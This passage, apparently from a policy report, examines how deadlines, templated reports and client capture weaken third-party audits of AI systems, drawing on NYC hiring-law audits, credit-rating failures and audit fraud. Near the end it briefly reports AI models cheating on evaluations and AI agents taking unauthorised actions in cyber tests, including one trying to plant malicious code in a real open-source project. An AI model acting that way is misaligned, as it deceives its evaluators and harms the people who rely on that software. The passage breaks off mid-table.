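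Dividing the work lets each group do what it knows, but somebody still has to decide whether the technical tests were good enough. That judgment is especially hard for agents, which can face an enormous range of situations. Brown says that an outside auditor can often only attack the agent or test small parts of it, then infer that the whole is probably safe. An accountant who has never tested an agent can check that the testers followed their plan, but may not notice that the plan was poor. The quarterly retests should help over time, since each gives the firm another chance to learn about the same client's system.

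### Whether newcomers lower quality

A newcomer can be better than an experienced assessor with too little time, which is often the alternative. In the earlier example, 210 clients want an assessment in the last three months, and established firms have time for only 120 full ones. Suppose that 63 of the clients, or 30%, have a serious problem, and that in a full assessment an experienced assessor has a 60% chance of finding it and a newcomer has a 30% chance. If each hour of work has the same chance of finding a problem that earlier hours missed, an experienced assessor with 57% of the time needed for a full assessment has a 41% chance of finding it.

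| Who does the work | Serious problems found, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Established firms assess all 210 clients in 57% of the proper time | 26 |
| Newcomers take 90 typical clients | 30 |
| Newcomers take 90 clients, including all 63 with a problem | 19 |

Newcomers who are only half as good still help if they get typical clients, because they free the established firms to do full assessments. They do harm if they attract too many of the clients with problems, which in this example means more than about 40 of 63. Many companies don't know about their own problems, so it is unlikely that all 63 would choose newcomers. But a company that knows its safeguards are weak and has a deadline to meet has an obvious reason to prefer an assessor who won't find out.

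Experience doesn't guarantee good assessments either, as Arthur Andersen and the promoted patent examiners showed. A newcomer with enough time may do better than a rushed veteran, at least on routine work.

Some newcomers also bring knowledge that established assessors lack. METR was fairly new to auditing when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, but it was expert in testing models for dangerous behaviour. A firm that sets up a month before a deadline because fees are high may be new to both auditing and testing models.

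New competitors may also make established firms less willing to report problems, as the history of credit ratings suggests.

Firms can limit the damage from inexperience by pairing beginners with veterans. In December 2025, 290 of CMMC's 633 certified assessors were qualified to lead an assessment, nearly one for each of the other 343. Pairing would be harder in frontier AI, where several new firms may have to share the same few specialists as supervisors.

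## Templated reports and narrow scopes

An assessor with too little time or experience can still deliver a professional-looking report on time by adapting one it wrote for another client. Reusing the format is often sensible, because a standard format sets out what every report must include, such as the system's version, the dates of testing and the number of tests, and helps readers compare systems. A templated report also copies the findings, without repeating the work that produced them. Both practices produce reports that look alike, so similarity alone is weak evidence that the findings were copied.

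Reusing template text saves too little time to make up for a rush, which makes it tempting to copy findings too. Suppose a proper engagement takes 100 hours, including 15 for writing, and a good template saves ten of those 15. In the earlier example of 210 late clients, the established firms had only 57% of the hours they needed, so they would be 43 hours short on each job. The template would cover less than a quarter of that shortfall. Copying the findings as well could cover all of it, and the report might look no different.

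An assessor can also save time by doing only what the law requires. New York City's law on hiring software, for example, requires little.

### An audit that needs one calculation

Local Law 144 made New York City the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). The city has enforced the law since 5 July 2023. It covers software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates, but only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence. The employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool.

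The central calculation is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

**Impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group**

If the tool selects 30% of one group and 50% of another, the first group's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 0.60. The auditor repeats the calculation for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. Under US regulators' four-fifths rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 may be a sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no such limit, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.60 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

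Some tools score people instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor counts the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, which can hide a large difference among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, women's selection rate is a third of men's.

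With the applicant data in a spreadsheet, all this takes minutes. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their audit firm, Eticas.ai, built to automate the tests the law requires. Automating them could free an auditor to check whether the tool disadvantages older or disabled applicants, which the law doesn't require. But a client with a deadline has little reason to pay for additional checks.

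*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules also leave it to the auditor, or to a standards body, to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can even leave out data from certain periods if it discloses the omission.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find under the law up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discriminatory hiring software, but the team published its data and code so that others can check the results.

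Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real records. The researchers couldn't identify the source for the rest. In some audits based on test data, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so with enough invented applicants every impact ratio is close to 1, however biased the real tool is. Such an audit can meet the requirement to publish a ratio without providing any information about the tool.

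Real data was also incomplete. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several, a large majority had not. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.90, and rejects another 50 applicants who didn't state their sex. If those 50 were all women, women's true selection rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the impact ratio would be 0.60.

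Gerchick and colleagues calculated that, in this unlikely worst case, 70% of the ratios they could examine might be below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, but even then a single published figure of 0.90 is much less certain than it looks.

The researchers also found what they called "silent duplicates", identical results in reports that different employers had posted. All of them appeared in audits by DCI Consulting Group, and all but one concerned tools from the vendor HireVue. The duplicates don't prove copying, because the law lets employers that use the same tool pool their data, and the same data should produce identical results. But the reports often didn't disclose how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted them. An employer that sets a much higher pass mark than the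 others could be selecting people very differently, and the shared audit would not show it.

Wright and colleagues had earlier found only 13 different reports among those from 18 employers. They interpret the rule more strictly and argue that each employer must publish its own report.

A standard format would have made much of this easier to see. The reports came as documents, slides and web pages, and auditors disagreed about the basic formula. Under the law's definition, no impact ratio can exceed 1, because the most selected group is always in the denominator. Yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, mostly because auditors differed on which groups could serve as the comparison. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a machine-readable format with a version number and dates, and one public website for all the audits. If every report used the same format, software could find identical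 results in seconds.

### Missing audits and weak enforcement

Many employers have published no audit. In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues worked with 155 students who searched as a job applicant might, for up to half an hour per employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice about using an automated hiring tool.

The 95% of employers with no report did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use hiring software, or may use it in a way the law doesn't cover. Since employers decide for themselves whether they are covered, an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether one was required. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When they contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

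Auditors know more about what stays private. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed people in the industry for *Auditing Work* (2024). According to a partial summary by Wright and colleagues, several audit firms had clients that paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. Interviewees also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8.

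Part of that gap comes from the counting method. A tool with 30 impact ratios fails the four-fifths rule if one of them is below 0.8, so most tools could fail while nearly all the ratios pass. Gerchick and colleagues counted by audit and found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. So some clients do publish unflattering results, though the interviews are good evidence that others hide theirs.

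The city can fine those clients up to $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year for one continuous violation, but a bad impact ratio could be used as evidence in a discrimination case that costs much more. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client to risk the fine, especially if the city is unlikely to impose it.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. State auditors examined the same set and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had not used its workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

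Complaints didn't work well either. When the state auditors called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate all the possible violations the state had found. Timko and Schmidt were writing for DCI, the firm whose reports contained the duplicates. DCI gains business if enforcement gets stricter, but Timko and Schmidt's numbers match DLA Piper's.

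### How much of this the deadline explains

The New York deadline could have caused a rush. The city postponed it twice and issued its final rules only in April 2023, three months before enforcement began. Wright and colleagues say one possible reason for a missing report is a wait for an auditor, since the auditing industry was new.

Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports for 2023 and 19 for 2024 up to early November, and only 13 of the first 25 had a successor. If a queue had been the main problem, the number of reports should have risen once auditors caught up. The 44 reports came from 11 known auditors, or about four each in 16 months. Auditors may have done many more that clients kept private, but the published ones alone would not have overloaded them.

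The law's scope and enforcement explain more than time pressure does. Its drafters chose the median test, pooled the data, protected only a short list of groups and let employers decide whether they were covered. An auditor with a year to spare could produce the same uninformative ratio. The withheld reports have more to do with lawsuits and weak enforcement than with time. The Center for Democracy & Technology also thinks the law's scope was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

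The New York case is therefore good evidence that a narrow legal minimum lowers quality, but poor evidence that deadlines do. Deadlines can still make the problem worse, because an assessor with plenty of time might do more than the minimum to protect its reputation, and those extra checks are the easiest to drop when ten clients want reports in the same month.

Other AI assessments may have similarly narrow scopes. Davis and colleagues cite a finding by Rismani and colleagues that more than 57% of measures for responsible AI examine the model, while only 3% examine the full system around it. A hurried assessor could run standard model tests and miss a failure in how a hospital or bank connected the model to its other software.

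Another reason the Illinois audits could become narrow is that auditors will check each developer against its own safety framework, so a developer that promises little will pass more easily. The required review of internal controls may limit this problem.

### Copied work at an audit firm

The best evidence of large-scale copying comes from financial auditing. In May 2024, the SEC (2024) charged the American audit firm BF Borgers and its owner with fraud affecting more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023. At least 75% of the filings that relied on the firm's work for 369 clients included audits or reviews that did not meet the required standards.

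An auditor's work papers record what the team tested and what it found. The SEC found that BF Borgers' staff, on the owner's instructions, copied papers from earlier engagements, changed the dates and passed them off as records of the current one. The papers described planning meetings that never took place and falsely stated that the partner in charge and a second reviewer had checked the work. Anyone inspecting the file would have seen what looked like the record of a complete audit.

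The firm and its owner agreed to pay a combined $14 million and accepted a permanent ban from auditing for the SEC's purposes, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC didn't name a deadline as the cause, but the volume of work suggests that deadlines may have played a part. The firm worked on more than 1,500 filings in 30 months, or over 50 a month, and each had a legal due date. Many would have been quarterly reviews, which take less work than a full audit, but the firm clearly took on more work than it did properly.

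The ban took effect immediately, so any remaining clients that needed an auditor had to start looking at the same time. Exposing a firm that copies its work can therefore create a new rush at other firms. The effect could be worse in AI assessment, where far fewer firms are available to take on the clients.

In 2026 an anonymous group accused Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, of fabricating audit reports, including the SOC 2 security reports that many AI companies show their customers. The group described itself as former customers and said it based its investigation on a leaked spreadsheet. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group alleged that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, including their grammatical mistakes. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that Delve disputes the accusations and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates.

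Anonymous accusations are much weaker evidence than the SEC's findings, and similar wording across reports is not conclusive. For instance, companies that use the same password management software may well need the same paragraph about it. The more serious allegation is that the reports' conclusions were written in advance, which a standard template would not explain. Dated test records for individual clients would be better evidence for either side than comparing the text.

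### When thousands of companies use the same text

Standard text can spread mistakes as quickly as good practice. Before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, websites across Europe hurried to add notices asking visitors to accept tracking. Degeling, Utz and colleagues followed 6,579 popular EU sites for *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (2019). By the end of May, 62.1% displayed a cookie notice, 16 percentage points more than in January. Of the sites that already had a privacy policy, 72.6% updated it close to the deadline.

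Many sites used ready-made consent notices from a few suppliers. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 popular British sites that used the five most common suppliers. Only 11.8% met what the researchers considered the minimum legal requirements. In a small experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. A supplier that leaves the button out of its default design can therefore raise consent rates on thousands of sites.

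The deadline did get notices onto websites, so counting notices would have made it look successful. The second study didn't compare ready-made notices with ones that companies wrote themselves, and the companies' own notices may have been no better. Neither kind needed approval from an independent assessor. In AI assessment, a few firms could sell the same test plan to hundreds of clients before a deadline. If the plan leaves out an important test, all of those clients will have the same gap.

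### Signs of a templated AI report

A reader who has only the finished report can still look for some signs:

| Sign | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| No version of the model or software | The assessor may have tested an earlier system, or none |
| No dates for the testing or the data | The results may come from last year's report |
| No number of tests or people | A ratio based on 20 applicants looks as solid as one based on 20,000 |
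| No failed tests or unexpected results | The assessor may have tested very little, or left out bad news |
| No limits on the conclusion | Every real test leaves something out |
| The same figures in another client's report | The clients may share data, or the assessor may have copied the results |

None of these is proof. In 86% of the New York audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it, and many of those audits were probably genuine but careless. One auditor gave its clients "pass" verdicts even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. It had never published a "fail", but its clients may have kept their failures private.

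Dates are also easy to fake, as BF Borgers showed. It is harder to invent details that could only come from testing the particular system, such as an odd failure, a test that broke halfway, or a result the assessor couldn't explain. It is also a good sign when assessors say frankly what they had no time to do. Apollo Research went further with Claude Opus 4.6 and declined to give a formal assessment.

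A customer can also ask the assessor for a redacted report on another client and compare the two. The headings and the description of the method should match. If the findings match as well, the customer should ask to see the test records.

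## How assessors come to depend on their clients

An assessor that has enough time, knows the work and keeps honest test records may still leave a problem out of its report because it depends too much on the client to risk upsetting it. This kind of client capture mainly lowers the second term of the quality formula, the chance that an assessor reports what it has found.

### Where the dependence comes from

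Assessors depend on their clients most obviously for fees. The share of an assessor's income that one client provides matters more than the amount, since a firm with hundreds of clients can survive losing any one of them. US rules have limited this share for credit-rating agencies since 2007. A registered agency may not get more than 10% of its annual revenue from a single client (SEC, 2009). An AI auditor funded entirely by fees from the six companies in the White House accord would exceed that limit, because at least one of them would have to provide at least a sixth of its revenue.

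Repeat work gives an assessor more to lose by criticising a client. If clients pay £200,000 a year and usually stay for five years, an assessor that loses one over a critical first report loses the £800,000 it expected over the next four years. A long relationship also helps the assessor learn where the client's weak points are.

An assessor that also sells advice may end up checking its own work. A firm that designed a developer's monitoring system will find it awkward to report later that the system doesn't work. In 2009 the SEC forbade credit rating agencies to rate a security if they had advised on how to structure it.

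A developer that doesn't pay an assessor can still influence it by controlling access and reviewing the report before publication.

A client can also shop for a lenient assessor by approaching several and using whichever gives the best result. This works even if every assessor is honest. Suppose a system deserves to fail, but each assessor has a 30% chance of passing it by mistake. If the client can quietly try three assessors, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of getting at least one pass rises to 66%.

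All of these arrangements give a client a chance to influence an assessor. Showing that a client did so requires evidence, such as a changed finding or an analyst who lost an assignment after the client complained. Investigators found a lot of such evidence at the credit-rating agencies, but there is much less public evidence from AI assessment.

### Why scarce assessors may still give way

A rush ought to make assessors more independent. An assessor with a waiting list can quickly replace a client that walks out, whereas in a quiet month its staff might sit idle. It can therefore insist on proper access and the right to publish. But this only works if the client needs the report more than the assessor needs the client, which varies a lot between the coming deadlines:

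| Work | What the client loses if no assessor accepts its terms | Who probably has the upper hand |
|---|---|---|
| EU product that needs a notified body | The right to sell the product | The assessor |
| Illinois audit | Up to $1 million for a first violation, and some reputation | The assessor, if few firms qualify |
| White House accord | Little, since it can hire almost anyone | The client |
| Evaluation before a model's release | A section of the system card | The developer |

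Pre-release evaluators probably have the weakest bargaining position in the field, even though their skills are among the scarcest. A developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can usually release the model without that evaluator.

Even an assessor that has no fear of losing a client has a financial reason to avoid disputes. When fees are high and the assessor could fill all its time with other work, a two-week dispute over one finding costs it two weeks of other clients' fees. It may drop the point just to start the next job.

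Clients also gain bargaining power once the deadline has passed. A firm that doubles its staff for the August 2028 deadline has to find work for them in 2029, when most of the products already have certificates. Its most likely source of work is the clients it has just assessed, so it has a reason to be lenient with them from the first assessment.

### The mortgage-rating boom

Before the 2008 financial crisis, a few credit-rating agencies had more work than they could easily handle, but banks still pressured them into giving in.

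A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a debt is to be repaid. Investors once paid for ratings by subscription. In 1970 the rating agencies switched to charging the issuer of the debt, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the 2011 report of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The subcommittee compared this issuer-pays model to a home seller hiring an appraiser on the buyer's behalf.

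The worst failures involved mortgage securities. A bank would pool home loans and sell the right to the payments in slices called tranches. The top tranche was paid first, so it was the safest and usually had an AAA rating. A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, did the same with a pool of other debts, often including risky tranches of mortgage pools. A larger AAA tranche let the bank raise money more cheaply. Laws also required some banks, insurers and pension funds to hold highly rated debt, which the subcommittee listed as a further pressure on the agencies to give high ratings.

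The work brought in a lot of money. Moody's revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to $2,259 million in 2007 (Becker and Milbourn, 2011, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*). In July 2008, SEC staff published findings from their examination of Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. They found that the number and complexity of deals had risen substantially from 2002, and that at two of the agencies the growth in CDO staff did not appear to match the growth in deals. They also found that none of the three agencies had checked the loan data that banks gave them, though no rule required them to.

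The examiners found several ways that business interests could influence ratings. Each agency restricted analysts from discussing fees with issuers but let other key people in the rating process do so. Analysts appeared to know when their firm had a business interest in winning a deal. The agencies also departed from their models without recording why, so nobody could check later whether a departure was sound or had been made to favour the issuer.

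In a 2006 email the subcommittee obtained, a UBS banker warned S&P that a stricter new model would kill S&P's mortgage business and might force UBS to use only Moody's and Fitch. Richard Michalek, a former Moody's analyst, told the subcommittee that several banks had asked Moody's to keep him off their deals, and his manager at the time confirmed it. Another Moody's manager, Yuri Yoshizawa, admitted removing analysts from certain banks' deals. She said she did it to protect them from abuse, but she couldn't recall ever banning an abusive banker instead.

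Managers inside the agencies added to the pressure. In October 2007, when Moody's was downgrading CDOs every day, its CDO managers were asked by email whether they should worry that their share of deals had slipped from over 98% to 94%.

Closing dates influenced some of the decisions. A Moody's analyst working on a UBS deal called Lancer II thought her colleagues' objection was reasonable, but proposed accepting the bank's approach, partly because of the timetable for closing. S&P analysts thought Bear Stearns was assuming it would recover too much from bad loans in three deals due to close that month. They let the deals through and agreed that the bank would fix the problem in later ones. An S&P director made a similar offer to Goldman Sachs because "time is of the essence".

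Bankers then treated these exceptions as precedents. One Moody's analyst worried that the staff couldn't give complicated deals enough attention, and that Credit Suisse was taking advantage of both the light review and the earlier concessions. After Moody's accepted a stopgap "for this deal only", the bank asked for it again on the next deal. An assessor that makes an exception to meet a deadline may therefore keep making it when there is no hurry.

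The rating of a CDO called Vertical is harder to interpret. UBS was hoping to complete it by 10 April 2007. With less than two weeks to go, an S&P analyst complained that the bank would not follow S&P's rules for modelling the cash flows. An S&P director thought that such deals were unlikely to perform. One tranche then failed the model by a hundredth of a percentage point. The analysts kept working and found a mistake that had made the model too strict, and the tranche passed. On 10 April S&P gave eight of the nine tranches investment-grade ratings, meaning it considered them fairly safe. By October, Moody's had cut all but one of the tranches to junk.

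The correction may well have been genuine. But analysts who look for mistakes only when a deal fails will find those that make ratings too low and miss those that make them too high. The same could happen to an AI evaluator whose client disputes only the bad results.

The agencies sometimes resisted pressure from banks. In 2004 S&P lost a large deal from the Japanese bank Mizuho because it demanded much more protection against losses than Moody's did, although its staff then discussed how to avoid losing other deals. In 2007 Merrill Lynch agreed to pay Moody's a higher fee and said it expected further work towards "some middle ground" on the ratings. Moody's replied that the analysis should be independent of the fee. The subcommittee chose its examples from a huge number of documents, so they are weak evidence of how many ratings banks influenced, though they strongly support the claim that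 banks influenced some.

### How much the ratings changed

In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) measured the effect across 916 CDOs, using data from one of the top agencies. They compared the share of each CDO that the agency's main model would have rated AAA with the share the agency actually rated AAA. The difference is the adjustment analysts made beyond the model.

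In the 2009 version of the paper, Griffin and Tang found that 84% of the adjustments increased the AAA share. On average they added 12.1% of the CDO's value. The largest went to the CDOs that looked weakest:

| CDOs, grouped by the model's result | AAA share under the model | Adjustment | Actual AAA share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth with the smallest AAA share | 42.6% | 26.8% | 69.4% |
| Fifth with the largest AAA share | About 85% | About zero | 85.3% |

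A model can leave out real protections, such as insurance or an experienced manager, and a good analyst should allow for them, so an adjustment isn't necessarily a favour. But these factors did not explain the adjustments, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. The analysts' changes apparently made the ratings less accurate than the model's output.

The agency was also lenient with its own standards. Before April 2007, more than nine in ten AAA tranches met only its standard for default risk at AA, the next grade down. Griffin and Tang estimated that without either kind of leniency, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average, lowering the value of the 916 CDOs by about $86 billion.

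The data don't include the analysts' reasons. Some may have been giving in to a bank, and others may have thought that an AAA tranche should be about 70 or 80% of a CDO. Banks could also use the agencies' software for free, so they often knew the likely result before they asked for a rating and could redesign a deal to suit the agency's model. An AI developer that knows an assessor's test questions has a similar advantage.

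### Why booms can make careless work pay

*Ratings quality over the business cycle* (Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, 2013) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on bankers threatening the rating agencies. In its model, the value of an agency's reputation changes with the economy, so the agencies' long-standing argument that they would not risk their reputations for a single fee may not always hold.

The argument is that an agency has to hire and keep good analysts to rate accurately, which is expensive but earns investors' trust, so issuers will pay for its ratings in future. In a boom, a careless agency can earn more now because there are more deals to rate. Its bad ratings are also less likely to be noticed, because fewer securities default. And accuracy becomes more expensive because other financial firms compete for the same analysts. An agency that cares only about profit will therefore rate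 less accurately in booms.

A simplified version of the choice is that careless work pays if:

**extra profit now > chance of exposure × future profit lost if exposed**

Suppose an agency would lose $10 million in future profit if it were caught doing careless work. In a normal year, careless work earns it an extra $1 million but has a 20% chance of being caught. The expected loss is $2 million, so careful work is more profitable. In a boom, the gain might be $2 million and the chance of being caught 5%. The expected loss is then only $500,000, so the agency makes more by being careless.

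Parts of this apply to AI deadlines. Assessors can earn more just before a deadline, and frontier developers compete with them for skilled testers. The low default rate has no exact counterpart, because a deadline doesn't make AI systems safer. But regulators who receive hundreds of reports in one month can check fewer of them closely, which also lowers the chance that a poor assessment will be exposed.

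The formula also suggests that a one-off rush is more dangerous than a recurring one. An Illinois auditor can expect work every year, so it has future profit to protect. A firm that enters the market only for the EU deadline in August 2028, and expects little work afterwards, has much less future profit to lose.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012) models how issuers shop for credit ratings. An agency privately learns whether a security is good or bad and offers the issuer a rating, which the issuer sees before paying for it. If the rating is poor, the issuer can leave it unpublished and try another agency. Sophisticated investors allow for this, but others take a published rating at face value.

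In this model, a credit rating agency is paid only if the issuer likes the rating, so it has an incentive to inflate bad ratings, limited by the risk of losing its reputation. A second agency makes it easier for issuers to shop for a favorable rating, and can therefore leave investors worse off than a monopoly would. Agencies are also more likely to inflate ratings in booms, when more investors are trusting and failures that would expose the agency are rarer.

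The problem is smaller if the client pays before it knows the result and if the public learns who did the work. OpenAI, for example, says it never makes an assessor's pay depend on the findings. But a client that can keep an assessment secret can still pay for two and publish only the more favorable one. A customer who only checks that a company has had an audit would then be relying on the assessment the client chose to publish.

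### What happened when a third agency grew

Many policymakers thought more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this on corporate bonds, where Moody's and S&P had long dominated. Fitch's share of ratings in the median industry rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, so they could compare industries.

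Becker and Milbourn found that where Fitch gained more market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less informative about bond prices and predicted defaults less well. In one version of the default test, companies that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade where Fitch's share was low, compared with 2.2 times as likely where its share was high.

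Harder-to-predict defaults don't seem to explain the result, because accounting figures predicted defaults no worse in the industries where Fitch grew fastest. Fitch's growth was also unrelated to an industry's profits or its demand for debt. Issuers shopping for a higher rating can't explain the result either, because Moody's and S&P rated almost every corporate bond that Fitch did. The established agencies seem to have become more lenient themselves.

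Studies disagree about whether competition between rating agencies inflates credit ratings. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) adjusted differently for the reasons Fitch grew in some industries and not others, and found no link between its market share and the level of ratings. Researchers assigned pollution auditors at random in the Indian state of Gujarat, but nobody did the same with rating agencies and issuers, so the results depend heavily on such statistical choices. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government debt, found that ratings from Moody's and S&P rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. Stronger regulatory pressure weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

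Rivals can also affect an assessor that keeps its clients. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* compares AAA CDO tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P with those rated by only one, and finds that the tranches with two ratings were more likely to default. If the only problem were issuers shopping around and dropping the stricter agency, the tranches with one rating should have done worse. The two agencies often disagreed about a CDO's risks but typically allowed AAA tranches of the same size, which suggests that the stricter agency adjusted its result to match its rival's. Agreement between two AI audits may therefore be less reassuring if the second auditor knew what the first had concluded.

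### Other reasons the ratings failed

Model error was a cause as well as client pressure. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010) points out that the agencies rated these products using cash-flow simulations, which are prone to such error. One input that was difficult to estimate was how often loans would default together. Suppose a tranche loses money only if two loans both default, and each has a 10% chance of doing so. The tranche has a 1% chance of a loss if the defaults are independent, but a 10% chance if the loans always default together, so an honest analyst who wrongly assumed independence could have underestimated the risk tenfold.

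Griffin and Tang list other explanations, including fraud and lax standards in mortgage lending, coding mistakes, and bad luck. S&P's president told Congress that virtually nobody had anticipated the crisis. But in 2006, some S&P staff were exchanging worried emails about mortgage fraud and falling house prices.

Client pressure can also prolong model errors. An S&P research director wrote in 2005 that the agency could have released a new model months earlier if it had not needed to "massage" the figures for riskier mortgages to protect its market share. Some errors in the old model therefore went uncorrected for longer. The rating record supports the claim that client pressure lowered quality, but it isn't enough to determine how much of the blame belongs to pressure, to bad models and to bad loans.

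### Pay, access and publication in AI evaluation

Some AI evaluators refuse developers' money. METR, for example, accepts no payment for its evaluations or its reviews of developers' risk assessments. But companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it free access and tokens, the units of text that developers charge for, which it uses for research, engineering and evaluations. Losing these would hurt METR, but less than losing a main source of income would.

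METR's list of evaluation reports shows how much it depends on developers for access to their models. It carried out 12 of the 15 evaluations in partnership with developers. The other three covered models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

Axios quoted Lawrence Chan on the need to stay on developers' "good side" but reported no case of an evaluator softening a finding for that reason.

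OpenAI has published more than most developers about its terms for assessors. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers all its third-party assessors payment, in money, free use of its models or both, and that some decline. Not tying pay to results removes the most direct incentive to please the client, but an assessor may still hope for work on the next model.

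Assessors also sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews their publications before approving them. It says it checks for confidential information and factual accuracy. But one contract excerpt it published requires an assessor to get written approval before publishing any of its work for OpenAI, and doesn't limit the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse. The terms of the agreement are also confidential.

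The same excerpt treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, including versions and snapshots that are never released. Assessors often learn the most from such versions, especially helpful-only ones. An excerpt from another agreement does let researchers publish non-commercial work based on the released version. But an assessor who found a problem in an early checkpoint would have to find it again in the released model before publishing under that term, and by then customers would already be using the model.

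So the contract gives OpenAI a way to suppress a finding. Some unwelcome findings have still been published. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated so often that its test scores were unreliable, and OpenAI published Apollo Research's doubts about its own short test of GPT-6 Astra. But readers can't see what an assessor removed from a draft or decided not to write. When the launch date is fixed, slow approval is nearly as useful to a developer as a refusal, because a report that appears two weeks late can't affect the launch.

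A developer can also withhold access altogether, as Anthropic did with the AI Security Institute before launching Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Similar US organisations reportedly got access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing of its models. The institute is publicly funded, so it does not depend on Anthropic for fees.

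The timing invites suspicion because, according to Ticong, the institute had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in its cyber tests a few weeks earlier, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. One agent had tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. If Anthropic withheld the next model because of that report, it punished an assessor for finding a problem.

No public evidence shows that it did, and there are other plausible reasons. The institute had run those tests with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic said that failures in security controls had contributed to the incident. It paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment of models under test. It may simply have wanted to prevent another incident.

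US policy may also have played a part. The US government had temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 in June, and Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to selected US organisations. British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American companies. But Ticong notes that the institute got to test Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had also limited that model to selected US organisations, so that restriction alone doesn't explain the change.

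Anthropic had not answered ITPro's request for an explanation when the article appeared. The Cabinet Office said the institute was still working closely with the company. Other evaluators don't know the reason either, so they may wonder whether they could lose access over a critical report, and may word their next one more gently without being asked.

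## Rules for who may assess, who pays and who checks the work

Assessors worry about upsetting developers because developers choose who gets the next job. The best evidence on what happens when someone else chooses the assessor comes from pollution audits in India.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, samples the waste water and chimney smoke, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the rules in 2009 and 2010 for a random half of 473 factories in two industrial regions (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

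The old system already had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator certified each four-person audit team and checked it again every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

These rules had not stopped false reporting. Factories that disclosed a price paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but 59% of the readings independent engineers took were over the limit.

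The new rules had four parts:

| | Old rules | New rules |
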